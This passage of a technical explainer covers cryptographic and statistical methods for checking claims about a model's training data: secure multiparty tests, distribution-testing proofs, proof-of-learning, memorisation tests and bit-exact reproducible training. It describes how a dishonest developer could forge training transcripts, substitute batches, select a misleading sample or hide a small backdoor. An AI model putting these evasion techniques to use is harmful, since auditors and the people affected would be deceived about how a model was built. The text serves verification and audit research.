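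The second form deals with those. The bank sets the classifier to reject only 5% of true claims, allows no appeals, and runs the cryptographic test on a random sample of the lenders that passed. Let N be the number of accepted provers, z the number accepted falsely and n the number of spot checks. The probability that the checks catch exactly t false acceptances follows the hypergeometric distribution:

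P(T = t) = C(z, t) · C(N − z, n − t) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator is the number of possible samples of n provers, and the numerator is the number of those samples with exactly t cheats.

Suppose the bank has accepted 200 lenders, 10 of them falsely, and checks 60. It will most likely catch 3 of the 10, with a probability of 27%. The probability of catching 2 is 24%, and the probability of catching 4 is 20%. The researchers subtract the most likely number from the 10, which leaves 7 false acceptances and cuts the false acceptance rate by 30%. But the bank has a 38% chance of catching 2 or fewer. The 60 checks take 18 to 35 hours, compared with 60 to 117 hours for all 200.

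The spot checks provide information only about the lenders the bank checked. Before the checks, each accepted lender had a 5% chance of being a false acceptance. Afterwards, the 140 unchecked lenders contain 7 false acceptances on average, which is still 5%, so a customer of one of these lenders has learned nothing about it. The scheme can still deter cheating, because a lender that cheats and passes the first test faces a 30% chance of exposure. If it weighs only the expected gain and loss, it will be deterred when the penalty is more than about 2.3 times what it would gain by passing.

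The bank also has to know z, and the proposal is for it to estimate z from its own test models. The bank can use these to measure how often the classifier makes mistakes, but not how many real lenders have unbalanced files. Ten in 200 is also optimistic for the lender's claim. With the false rejection rate at 5%, the hardened classifier accepts 82% of false claims of 40 to 60% women. If 100 of 200 lenders made a false claim, 177 would pass, 82 of them falsely. Sixty spot checks would most likely catch 28 of those 82 and miss the other 54.

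### Testing data pooled by several parties

Competing companies may not want to rely on outside servers. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) is designed for organisations that want to train one model on their combined records without showing those records to each other. Its protocol lets them check whether the combined data are balanced before training starts, and it stays secure for an honest organisation even if all the others collude and break the rules.

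Running every test as a joint computation with that level of protection is slow. Chang and colleagues noticed that most of the work in a test involves only one party's records. A bank can count the women in its own file in the ordinary way, then give every other bank an interactive zero-knowledge proof that it counted correctly. The joint computation only has to combine the proven counts and apply the test. Each proof runs between two parties, and many run at the same time, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of parties rather than to its square or cube.

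Each bank must load its data before it learns which tests the others want, which keeps it from adjusting the file to pass. It loads them twice, though, once for the proofs and once for the joint training, so the others need to know that both copies are the same. For this the parties jointly draw a random number β and combine the values x₁, x₂, … of each copy into one sum:

x₁β + x₂β² + x₃β³ + …

For example, the proofs might use the records 1, 0, 1 and the training 1, 1, 0. Both contain two women, so a simple count would match. If β is 3, the first copy gives 3 + 27 = 30, which is 13 modulo 17, and the second gives 3 + 9 = 12. Only 2 of the 17 possible values of β, 0 and 1, would give the same result for both copies. The real protocol works modulo a prime close to 2⁶², and it also adds a random number to the sum so that the sum reveals nothing about the data. For a file with 860,000 values,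 the chance that two different copies agree is about two in ten trillion.

Chang and colleagues tried the protocol on a bank's telemarketing records. Two parties each held 41,188 records with 21 attributes per record, and the whole set of tests took 29 seconds.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Loading the data for the proofs | 0.27 |
| Checking that every value is in its permitted range | 5.40 |
| Distribution of age | 0.76 |
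| Joint distribution of age, job, marital status and education | 22.3 |
| Mean, variance and comparison of call lengths | 0.12 |
| Checking that both copies match | under 0.01 |

Doing everything as a joint computation took between 77 and 264 times as long, depending on the number of parties. The range check would expose a lender that entered 2.4 for each woman. The check on the two copies takes almost no time, but it links the tested data to the model only because the parties then train inside the joint computation. They accept the extra training time anyway, since they have no other way to train together without showing each other their records.

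The joint distribution takes the longest to compute, but it captures combinations of attributes that a single share can miss. A file could have 48% women and yet hardly any women over 50. To test four attributes together, a party would have to sort its records into 37,500 combinations of values without revealing where any record went, which takes about 10⁵ seconds. Chang and colleagues avoid this with a random summary of the data. A pseudorandom function assigns +1 or −1 to each combination, each party adds up the signs of its records, and the process repeats with 200 different functions. The parties then compare these 200 totals with those expected from the desired distribution.

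This works because the squared difference between the totals is, on average, the sum of the squared differences for the separate combinations. Suppose one combination has 3 records too many and another has 3 too few. The difference between the totals is 0 if the two combinations get the same sign and 6 or −6 if they get opposite signs. Its square is therefore 0 half the time and 36 the other half, which averages to 18, or 3² + 3². With 200 repetitions, the estimate was accurate to within a factor of about 1.1, and for large numbers of combinations the method was up to 10,000 times faster than sorting.

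A statistical test of this kind is stricter than the lender's range when the file is large. Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard one for shares, checks whether a deviation from the target is larger than chance would explain. The lender's balanced file has 48,200 women among 100,000 records. With a target of 50%, the statistic is 129.6, far above the usual limit of 3.84, so the file would fail. At that size, the test allows a deviation of only about 310 women either way, while a file of 100 records would pass with 41 women. A bank that mainly cares whether women are reasonably represented should ask for a range.

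A single lender could use part of this protocol to prove its count to the bank directly, without anyone having to trust two outside servers. This would replace only DistCheck, not the retraining. The lender would need a new interactive proof for each bank, whereas a single non-interactive proof would work for all of them but take longer to produce. For range checks on 100,000 values, Chang and colleagues measured 30 seconds for the non-interactive system and 3.4 seconds for their own with two parties. They expected the non-interactive system to be faster with 11 or more parties.

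Every test also reveals something about the data, because the verifier learns whether the data passed. One answer reveals little, but a verifier that can choose the range for each test could find the exact number of women among 100,000 records in 17 tests, by halving the possibilities each time. Chang and colleagues suggest an approved list of tests or a limit on how many a party may request. A lender that deals with several banks would have to apply the limit to all of them together, since the banks can compare their answers.

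## Checking a claim about the population behind the dataset

The lender claims that 45 to 55% of its 100,000 records describe women, and counting the records settles that. The file alone is not enough to settle a claim about the population behind it, which concerns the people who apply to the lender or the process that turned some of them into records. If 38% of applicants are women, the file with 48,200 women still meets the lender's claim but overstates the share of women among applicants by about ten points.

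Laws on representativeness seem to require a claim about the population behind the dataset. Article 10(3) of the AI Act sets requirements for training data that depend partly on the people on whom the provider intends to use the system. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a US bill that Duddu and colleagues quote, would require companies to keep track of how representative a dataset is and how they measured this, including "the distribution of the population".

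Duddu and colleagues assume that both parties already know the distribution the data come from, and their method uses the population only to set the required range. A supervisor who knows the 38% figure can require 35 to 41% women, and an exact count then shows whether the dataset meets that requirement. The lender's balanced file would fail. The problem is harder when the supervisor doesn't know the figure, or when one share isn't enough to describe the population.

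A dataset's statistics may reveal very little about the population behind it if the lender chose the records. In the earlier example, 85% of the 400,000 older records are about men, which leaves 60,000 about women. The lender could pick 48,200 women who repaid on time and 51,800 men without regard to repayment. The share of women would be right, but the file would be badly misleading about how women repay. If the lender had instead drawn 100,000 applicants at random, the share of women in the file would very probably be within half a percentage point of the share among applicants, and other shares would be about as close.

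### Opening a random sample of the file

In the simplest check, the bank samples records itself, though only from the file. The lender first commits to the records in a hash tree. It makes a separate commitment to each record, hashes these commitments in pairs, then hashes the new values in pairs, and so on until one hash is left, the root. For 100,000 records this takes 17 rounds. The bank chooses positions at random only after the lender has published the root. For each position, the lender opens the commitment and reveals the 17 neighbouring hashes that the bank needs to recompute the root. The bank rejects the file if the result doesn't match the published root or if the lender refuses to open a record.

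Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of records that the bank has to open. Let p be the share of women in the file and p̂ the share among m opened records. The inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. Solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2 / 0.05) / (2ε²) = 3.689 / (2ε²)

With a margin ε of one percentage point, or 0.01, the formula gives 18,444.4, so the bank needs 18,445 records. The formula doesn't include the size of the file, so the same number would be enough for a file of ten billion records. It would be about one in 540,000 of those records, but it is 18% of the lender's file. Halving the margin quadruples the number of records needed.

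The bank can open fewer records because it only needs to know whether the share of women is between 45 and 55%. For a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, it opens 7,205 records and accepts if the whole interval around its estimate is within that range. A file with 48.2% women passes at least 95% of the time.

That still shows the bank the incomes, debts and missed payments of 7,205 people. The lender could commit to each column separately and open only the sex column, but then the bank couldn't tell whether the entries belong to real borrowers. If the bank only wants the share of women, the cryptographic count from the previous section is exact, takes little compute and reveals no records.

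Sampling is more useful when somebody has to look at the records or compare them with the world, because a joint computation can't contact a borrower to confirm a record. If the lender had invented 1% of its records, checking 300 random ones against an outside source would have a 95% chance of finding at least one invented record. Sampling would probably miss a handful of harmful records.

### Proofs for a verifier who can sample the population

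Suppose the supervisor can draw people at random from the population itself. It can then estimate the share of women to within one percentage point from 18,445 draws, without the lender's help. That help becomes valuable when the property involves many categories, like the 37,500 combinations of age, job, marital status and education in the bank records mentioned earlier. The supervisor might ask how many of these combinations occur at all, or how far the population is from being spread evenly over them.

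If N is the number of categories, both questions take on the order of N / log N samples without help, according to *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022). With a prover who knows the distribution but may lie, about √N samples are enough. For 37,500 categories, that is roughly 3,600 samples without the prover and 194 with it, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors that can be large.

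*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) introduced the model. If the distribution has the property and the prover is honest, the verifier should accept with high probability. If the distribution is at least ε away from having the property, in total variation distance, the verifier should reject with high probability whatever the prover does. The original definition sets no requirement for distributions in between, though the later protocols also accept distributions that are merely close to having the property.

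Chiesa and Gur show that a single message from the prover can help with any property. The prover sends a full description of the distribution. The verifier checks that the description has the property, then uses about √N / ε² samples to check that it matches the real distribution. For some properties, such as uniformity, where every category is equally likely, no proof can reduce the number of samples further. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Verification of Statistical Properties*. An honest prover for the uniform distribution knows nothing that the verifier couldn't work out alone, so the verifier could generate the prover's messages itself. If it needed fewer than about √N samples with a prover, it would also need fewer without one, which is known to be impossible.

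For certain properties, a conversation with the prover lets the verifier use far fewer samples than a single message would. In one example from Chiesa and Gur, the categories are numbers and the prover claims that no two neighbouring numbers both occur. The verifier draws a few numbers, adds 1 to each with probability ½, sends the results to the prover and asks for the originals. If only 2, 5 and 9 occur and the verifier draws a 5 but sends a 6, the prover knows the original was 5 because 6 never occurs. But if 5 and 6 are both common, a 6 may be a shifted 5 or a real 6, and the prover has to guess. The verifier needs a constant number of samples, while a tester without a prover needs about √N. The property is artificial, but hiding a coin toss from the prover also works for more useful properties.

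### One protocol step by step

Herman and Rothblum (2023), in *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*, use it to let a verifier learn how many categories there are at each level of probability. Applied to the 37,500 combinations, with the supervisor as verifier and the lender as prover, the protocol works as follows:

1. For each item on a list, the supervisor tosses a coin. On heads it draws a person from the population and writes down that person's combination. On tails it picks one of the 37,500 combinations at random. It sends the lender the list and keeps the tosses secret.
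2. The lender labels each combination with its approximate probability in the population, or marks it as never occurring.
3. The supervisor checks that no combination from a real person has the "never" mark. It also checks the labels against the random picks. If half the real people have combinations labelled 1 in 5,000, there must be 2,500 such combinations, so about 6.7% of the random picks should have that label too.
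4. The supervisor draws new people. If it holds 400 different combinations labelled 1 in 5,000, about 8% of the new people should fall into one of them.

Suppose the lender puts this label on a mixture of combinations. Half of the real people with the label have combinations with a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other half have combinations with a true probability of 3 in 10,000. The average is 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 5,000, so the label passes step 4. But the mixture contains about 3,333 combinations instead of 2,500, so 8.9% of the random picks get the label instead of 6.7%. To hide this, the lender would have to change the labels on random picks only, and it doesn't know which those are.

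In general, step 4 fixes the average of the true probabilities behind a label, and step 3 fixes the average of their reciprocals. Both averages can be right only if all the probabilities equal the label. Herman and Rothblum prove that this still holds with sampling error, so a lender whose labels are far from the truth will probably fail one of the tests. The supervisor estimates the probabilities of very common combinations from its own samples.

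### What the theorems cover

The protocols of 2022 and 2023 work for label-invariant properties, which stay the same when the categories swap names. The number of combinations that occur is label-invariant, but the share of women isn't, because swapping "woman" and "man" turns 38% into 62%. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) gave demographic statistics as an example of what the earlier work left out, and extended the proofs to any property that a circuit of limited depth can decide from a full description of the distribution. Later that year, *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) covered every property that a computer can decide from such a description in polynomial time.

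The table leaves out constants, the dependence on the required accuracy and, for the protocols, logarithmic factors.

| Method | Properties | Verifier's samples | Communication | Honest prover's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prover | Number of categories that occur, entropy, distance from uniform | N / log N | None | None |
| Chiesa and Gur, one message | Any | √N | N | Polynomial |
| Herman and Rothblum (2022) | Label-invariant | √N | √N | More than polynomial |
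| Herman and Rothblum (2023) | Label-invariant | √N | √N | N |
| Herman and Rothblum (May 2024) | Decidable at limited depth | N^(18/19) | N^(37/38), plus a term for depth | Polynomial |
| Herman and Rothblum (September 2024) | Decidable in polynomial time | √N | √N | Polynomial |

The exponent 18/19 helps little in practice. For a million categories it gives about 480,000 samples, compared with 1,000 for √N. The last protocol gets back to √N with four messages, but in return it is sound only against provers with limited computing power and relies on a secure hash function. The hash tree also relies on one, so a bank that accepts the tree has little reason to object.

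### Who can draw the samples

All of this depends on samples that the prover didn't choose. Herman and Rothblum say that a verifier with no access to the distribution can't verify anything about it. A financial supervisor might have access if it runs a credit register, or if it can order the lender to hand over applications that the supervisor picks from the complete log. But a register of loans granted would leave out everyone who was refused, and the lender uses its model on those people too. Article 74(12) of the AI Act gives the supervisor the right to see the training data, but that data isn't a sample of the population unless the lender made it one.

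A bank that wants to license the model is in a worse position, because its own customers may differ from the lender's applicants. Canonne and colleagues call it "deeply unrealistic" in many scenarios to expect each prospective buyer of a dataset to hold √N samples from the same source. The seller could provide samples by opening committed records, but it would then reveal large pieces of its data to one buyer after another. A proof based on those samples would also, again, be about the file rather than the population behind it.

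They respond by looking for claims that need only a constant number of samples. Two such claims are that a distribution is far from uniform and that two sellers' datasets differ from each other. But the lender's claim that a file resembles a population asserts that two distributions are close, and the verifier still needs at least about √N samples to check that.

The theorems are easiest to state for a prover who knows the whole distribution, but an honest lender has only its records. The 2023 protocol would require somewhat more than N of them. *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions* (Goldreich and Rothblum, 2025) shows that for some properties the prover can work with fewer samples than it would need to learn what it is proving.

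Both sides can leak private information. Canonne and colleagues point out that the earlier protocols let the verifier learn how many categories there are at each level of probability. The supervisor also sends the lender real people's combinations, and a rare combination can identify someone. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) addresses how to protect the verifier's sample.

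### When the prover picks the sample

A lender could avoid these difficulties by publishing a sample itself. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that a company that makes unfair decisions can publish, as evidence of fairness, a selection of cases that looks both fair and like a random draw from all its cases. In a simulated loan example, a detector compared the published cases with an independent reference sample. Its tests flagged a suitable selection about 5% of the time, the same rate expected for an honest sample.

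The unfairness in that example was in the company's decisions, but the reference sample listed only incomes and the sensitive attribute. Independent samples therefore help only if they include the columns needed to detect the unfairness. A supervisor who could draw past applications together with the lender's decisions could compare approval rates for men and women without the published sample.

An exact count wouldn't reveal the selection, because the published cases really do have the stated shares. If the lender's model was trained on different data, retraining would reveal that. Opening random records from a hash tree would work only if the tree covered all the cases and the verifier chose which to open. If the lender selects cases before committing to them, every opened record is genuine but the sample is still misleading. To prevent this, the lender would have to commit to each application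 and decision as it is made, before it knows which records would look good. The supervisor would also need an outside figure, such as the number of applications received, to check that none are missing.

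## Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Counting the records in a file doesn't show that the lender trained its model on them, and retraining on secret-shared data takes a lot of computation even for tiny networks. If the lender is willing to show its records to a verifier, the verifier can retrain the model in the ordinary way. This is quick for a small credit model, but for a large language model it takes as much computation as the original run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating only parts of it.

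### The training transcript

The developer first has to save a record of the run, known as a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the model processed them, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the batch size), the random seeds, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. Developers of large models save checkpoints anyway.

At each training step, the program takes a batch of records and computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the predictions on that batch. It then changes the weights slightly in that direction. The result depends only on the state before the step, the batch and the settings. A verifier can therefore start from any checkpoint, train on the listed batches and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

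With 100,000 records in batches of 64, one pass over the lender's file takes 1,563 steps, and 100 passes take about 156,000. If the lender saves 100 checkpoints per pass, the bank can check the training between two consecutive checkpoints by repeating about 16 steps. The transcript also shows how often the model processed each record, which a count of the file doesn't. A lender with a balanced file could use each man's record four times as often as each woman's, and 81% of the records the model processed would describe men.

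### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) wrote *Proof-of-Learning* to help developers prove that they had trained a model that somebody else claimed to own. Only the owner has the transcript of the training run, though a thief may have the final weights. The owner encrypts the transcript for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, so that nobody else can later claim to have published it first.

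The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover says they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test to see whether they fit the stated distribution. In experiments with two image-recognition networks, the test detected training after an average of seven steps for ResNet-20 and one step for ResNet-50. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own transcript. The lender that started from weights trained on 400,000 older records would also have to hand over a transcript of that earlier training.

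The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints and recomputes the largest movements in each pass. Honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who has to connect invented checkpoints to the stolen weights is likely to leave a large jump. If W is the reported checkpoint and W′ is the recomputed one, the verifier accepts the stretch when

d(W′, W) ≤ δ

Here d is a distance, such as the Euclidean distance between the two lists of weights, and δ is the tolerance.

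The tolerance is necessary because computers round, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total becomes 1.01. A graphics processor splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and the order of the additions can vary between processor models and between runs on the same processor. Jia and colleagues repeated the whole ResNet-20 run with the same data order and starting weights. The distance between the two results was 96% of the distance between two models trained independently. When they repeated single steps from saved checkpoints, the figure was 0.1%.

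The verifier therefore has to check short stretches of training and set δ above the rounding noise but well below the distance between unrelated models. A forger may still pass the check by keeping discrepancies below δ. The security analysis also considers only forgers who want to use less computing power than honest training takes. A lender that has already trained its model on an unbalanced file might be willing to use more to hide what data it used.

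### Testing what the model has just seen

Later researchers found ways to satisfy the check without doing the claimed training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to block these attacks and set a stricter goal, which they call proof of training data. If a prover trained on a dataset D* and obtained the weights W*, a verifier should, with high probability, accept the true transcript and reject any transcript that names a different dataset D. This should hold against any prover with realistic computing power, including one that uses more compute than the original run.

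One difficulty is that a prover might construct a second dataset that really would lead to the same weights. It could choose convenient starting weights, or design batches that push the model in the right direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, and r is a 32-bit number the prover chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If the lender changes one income in one record, both change completely, so the lender can't design a batch for a particular point in training.

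The number r lets honest developers run several experiments on the same data. It also allows about 4.3 billion seeds, so the rule doesn't stop the lender from training 200 models and keeping the one that favours certain customers. The defence also doesn't work for some linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights from any starting point. For larger networks, Choi and colleagues give an informal argument that finding a suitable seed is very hard, but no proof.

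The prover might also invent checkpoints and hope that the verifier doesn't repeat that part of the run. Choi and colleagues found a cheap test for this. A model's loss on a piece of data measures how badly the model predicts it. For data d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d

On average, a model's memorisation of training data peaks at the checkpoint right after it has trained on that data, then fades. The verifier can sample 1% of the data listed for each segment between checkpoints and look for this rise in memorisation. This requires running the model but not training it.

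The test can also put an upper bound on how much of the listed data the prover skipped. Suppose memorisation rises by less than some threshold for 10% of the held-out texts and 5% of the texts listed for the segment. Skipped texts should behave like held-out ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the threshold. If the prover had skipped more than half of the list, the skipped texts alone would put more than 5% of the list below the threshold. The prover therefore probably skipped no more than half.

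The main experiments used GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (pieces of text) with 18 checkpoints. Choi and colleagues found the same memorisation pattern in published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, with up to 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. They tried four kinds of false transcript:

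| False transcript | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Gluing: the transcript switches from one run to another | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of the data listed before the switch |
| Interpolation: invented checkpoints smooth over the jump | No rise in memorisation at the invented checkpoints |
| Subtraction: the prover skips 5, 50 or 95% of the listed data in a segment | Too many listed texts with a small rise; retraining can confirm it |
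| Addition: the prover also trains on unlisted data | Unusually large changes in the weights, and a mismatch on retraining |

Data addition is the hardest to catch, because the verifier can't test whether the model memorised data that the verifier has never seen. If the prover adds data throughout the run, retraining a few random segments will probably expose it. A large addition to a single segment moves the weights unusually far, so the verifier knows which segment to check. But both checks can miss a modest addition to a few segments.

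The lender would have to add about 7,100 records of men, or 7% of the file, to push the share of women in its training data from 48.2% to below 45%. In the experiments, retraining detected additions of 50% from the same source and 5% from a very different one (computer code mixed into web text). The experiments don't show whether the lender would be caught, because its addition would be much smaller than the first and more like the existing data than the second. If the lender claimed that its data contained no women, a single hidden record of a woman would make the claim false, and the method can't detect a single record.

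The verifier needs 1.3% of the computing power used for training to run the new tests. For each segment, it computes the loss on four samples, each 1% the size of the segment's training data, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a training step. Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments adds another 5.6%.

Choi and colleagues say their strategies are "not provably robust" and call them an opening proposal. Their method can miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, if the developer inserts them with a little extra data or a small change to the weights. They also suspect that a developer could combine several attacks, or secretly lower the learning rate to disguise large changes. The memorisation test might need adjusting for the lender's model, which processes a small file 100 times.

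### Repeating a run exactly

If two parties could repeat a run and get exactly the same weights, the tolerance could be zero. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical weights across three types of Nvidia graphics processor. In their method, the trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each layer's result to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between processors.

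Some differences survive rounding because two nearly equal numbers can lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If both parties round to two decimals, for instance, the trainer may round 0.12501 to 0.13 while the auditor rounds 0.12499 to 0.12. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded numbers near a boundary, and the auditor copies the trainer's choice when its own result is on the other side.

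Once honest runs agree exactly, the lender and the auditor can compare hashes instead of weights. Each builds a hash tree over its checkpoints, like the one the lender built over its records, and they compare the roots. If the roots differ, they go down the tree, following the branch with the earliest disagreement at each level. With a checkpoint after every one of the lender's 156,000 steps, they would find the first disputed step in 18 rounds. A judge then has to repeat only that step to see who is wrong, so a dishonest auditor can't get away with falsely claiming that the lender cheated.

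Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on Shakespeare. The trainer's and auditor's weights matched for every pair of processors. The logging made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The compressed log for ResNet-50 was 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 terabytes for the full 100 passes, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the logged decisions in each step.

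The auditor has to repeat the whole run, so the method reduces the judge's work but not the auditor's. A trainer that knows which processor the auditor will use can also steer the result slightly by choosing the rounding directions in close cases. Any resulting model would still come from the listed data and settings. Srivastava and colleagues think the danger is small but leave a full analysis to future work.

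### Larger runs

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) avoid rounding logs by making different processors do the arithmetic in the same way. Their employer, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in a fixed order, always rounds at the same points, treats extremely small numbers as zero because Apple's graphics processors do, and computes each random number from the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of processors. An auditor with one processor can therefore repeat a whole cluster's work, one processor's share at a time, and get the same bits.

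They used it to train a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using 48 Nvidia H100 processors for about four weeks. After each of several failures, they restarted the run and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the earlier ones. The training data are public, so anyone can also check a claim about their distribution. General web pages supply 66.7% of the tokens, educational pages 13.3%, code 12%, and scientific and mathematical text 8%.

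The reproducible software was slow: on the same 48 processors, an ordinary optimised program processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second. The ratio rose to 6.7 when the reproducible program also hashed its state at every step, as it did in the real run. Both ratios understate the slowdown, because the team had switched to 8-bit arithmetic to save time. With 16-bit arithmetic in both programs, the ratio was 8.8. After 400 billion tokens, the 8-bit model's training loss differed from that of an ordinary 16-bit run by about 0.2, on a loss of about 2.6.

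At the speed of the original run, one H100 would need about 22 minutes to replay a typical step and 3.7 years to replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. They published a hash for every step but a full checkpoint only for every hundredth, so a volunteer checking a step in between presumably has to replay the steps since the last checkpoint too. If only one of the 80,957 steps were false, replaying 1,000 random ones would miss it 99% of the time. The volunteers also have to rely on Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic.

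Exact repetition takes fewer resources if the verifier can use the same type of machine as the developer. *DASH* (2026) describes training that gives identical results from run to run as increasingly standard in industry, mainly because it helps engineers find faults. It reports that using this mode for attention, a central operation in language models, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule made the backward pass, which computes gradients, up to 1.28 times as fast.

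Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model generates part of its training data during the run. An auditor would have to reproduce the generated text as well as the updates. The data-derived seed of Choi and colleagues doesn't work here because, as *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also notes, the data can't be hashed before they exist. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical outputs from 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The technique reduced throughput by about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, cut that loss to about 34% and, with a project called slime, extended the technique to reinforcement learning. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents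 arithmetic routines that give the same result however many processors share the work of a layer, so that the program that generates text and the program that trains on it produce bit-for-bit identical results.

### Different data, the same update

Repeating a step shows that the listed batch produces the reported change in the weights, but it doesn't rule out that another batch would produce the same change. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) calls two datasets forgeable if records from one can replace records from the other without changing any update by more than a small error.

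This is possible because the gradient of a batch is the average of its records' gradients. For a single weight, two men's records with gradients of 2 and 6 average to 4, and so do a man's and a woman's records with gradients of 3 and 5. A real model has thousands or billions of weights, and the averages must approximately match for all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues search for a match by drawing many random batches and keeping the one whose update is closest. If the remaining difference is smaller than the tolerance, the verifier can't distinguish it from rounding noise.

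They were concerned with people who ask a company to delete their data and remove its influence from a model. The company could replace those people's records in the transcript, keep the same model and claim to have trained it without them. The lender could similarly train on the file with 80% men, then search the balanced file for batches that produce nearly the same updates, and list those. The checkpoints would be genuine and the listed file would be balanced, but the unbalanced file would have produced the model.

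Requiring exact reproduction makes forgery much harder. *zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes approximate forgery, where the two gradients differ slightly, from exact forgery, where they are identical. A verifier that requires identical bits rejects approximate forgery unless the difference disappears in rounding. Exact forgery remains possible when two records are identical in all the data used to train the model. If the lender leaves sex out of the model's inputs, replacing a man with a woman who has the same income, debts and payment history changes the share of women in the training data without changing the model's weights.

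The seed rule of Choi and colleagues also makes forgery harder. A forger needs to choose which substitute goes into which batch, but the hash of the substitute file fixes the order, and any change to the file shuffles it again. They state that this rules out the forged transcripts in the earlier literature. The rule doesn't help when records have identical inputs and the hashes cover only those inputs, so the lender should hash the sex column too, even if the model never uses it.

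*The Measure of Deception* (2025) bounds the volume of the set of substitute data that would reproduce a batch's update to within a given error. A small volume suggests that suitable substitutes are rare. But turning the volume into a probability requires assumptions about how the data are distributed, and a forger who searches for substitutes isn't drawing them at random.

The phrase "trained on this dataset" therefore describes how a model came about and can't be inferred from its weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only deletion claim an outsider can audit is that the company ran a particular algorithm designed to be audited. The lender's claim should likewise be that it ran a stated program on a file with a given hash, with the hash determining both the starting weights and the order of the data. Even then, a verifier can confirm that the listed data lead to the model but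 not that the lender used nothing else, which would require accounting for all of the lender's computation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists verifying that a dataset was not used in training as an open problem.

### Who has to see the data

Every one of these methods requires showing somebody the records. Jia and colleagues let the prover publish only hashes at first and reveal records when the verifier asks for them, but checking even a small part of the run can expose most of a small file. If Q is the number of stretches checked per pass, k the number of steps in each, S the number of steps per pass and E the number of passes, the expected share of records revealed is

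1 − (1 − Qk/S)ᴱ

If the bank repeats 1% of each of the lender's 100 training passes, it will see about 63% of the borrowers' records, because each pass shuffles them differently. If it repeats 10% of each pass, it will see practically all of them. If a language model were trained on each text only once, the verifier would see only the share of the data that it checks.

Choi and colleagues assume a verifier whom the developer trusts with the data, weights and code. To limit leaks, they suggest running the checks on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Until then, the developer would share only hashes. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor needs everything required to repeat the full run. OPEN-1B avoids the problem by publishing all its data, which the lender can't do.

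*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considered such checks for developers who train on data from a public trust, and warned that commercial concerns could make those developers reluctant to reveal transcripts and weights. The lender's natural verifier is the financial supervisor, which will be entitled to see the training data anyway. The bank could accept the word of an auditor that both sides trust, but without one, the lender would need a proof that hides the data.

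## Proving the training run with cryptography

A lender that doesn't trust any auditor with its records can prove its training run in zero knowledge. The bank receives a proof instead of the data and can check that proof in seconds or minutes. Producing the proof is the hard part, and it can take a thousand times as long as the training run itself.

### The full statement

The lender publishes a commitment to its data, C_D, and a commitment to its model, C_M. It also publishes the training program, Train, including the architecture, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. It then proves that it knows a dataset D, a model M, a random seed r and two random strings ρ_D and ρ_M that satisfy all of these conditions:

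- C_D = Com(D; ρ_D)
- C_M = Com(M; ρ_M)
- 0.45 ≤ p(D) ≤ 0.55
- M = Train(D, r)

Com is the commitment function, and ρ_D and ρ_M are random strings that keep the commitments from revealing anything. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined a proof of training with the two commitments and the training equation. The lender's claim adds the condition on p(D).

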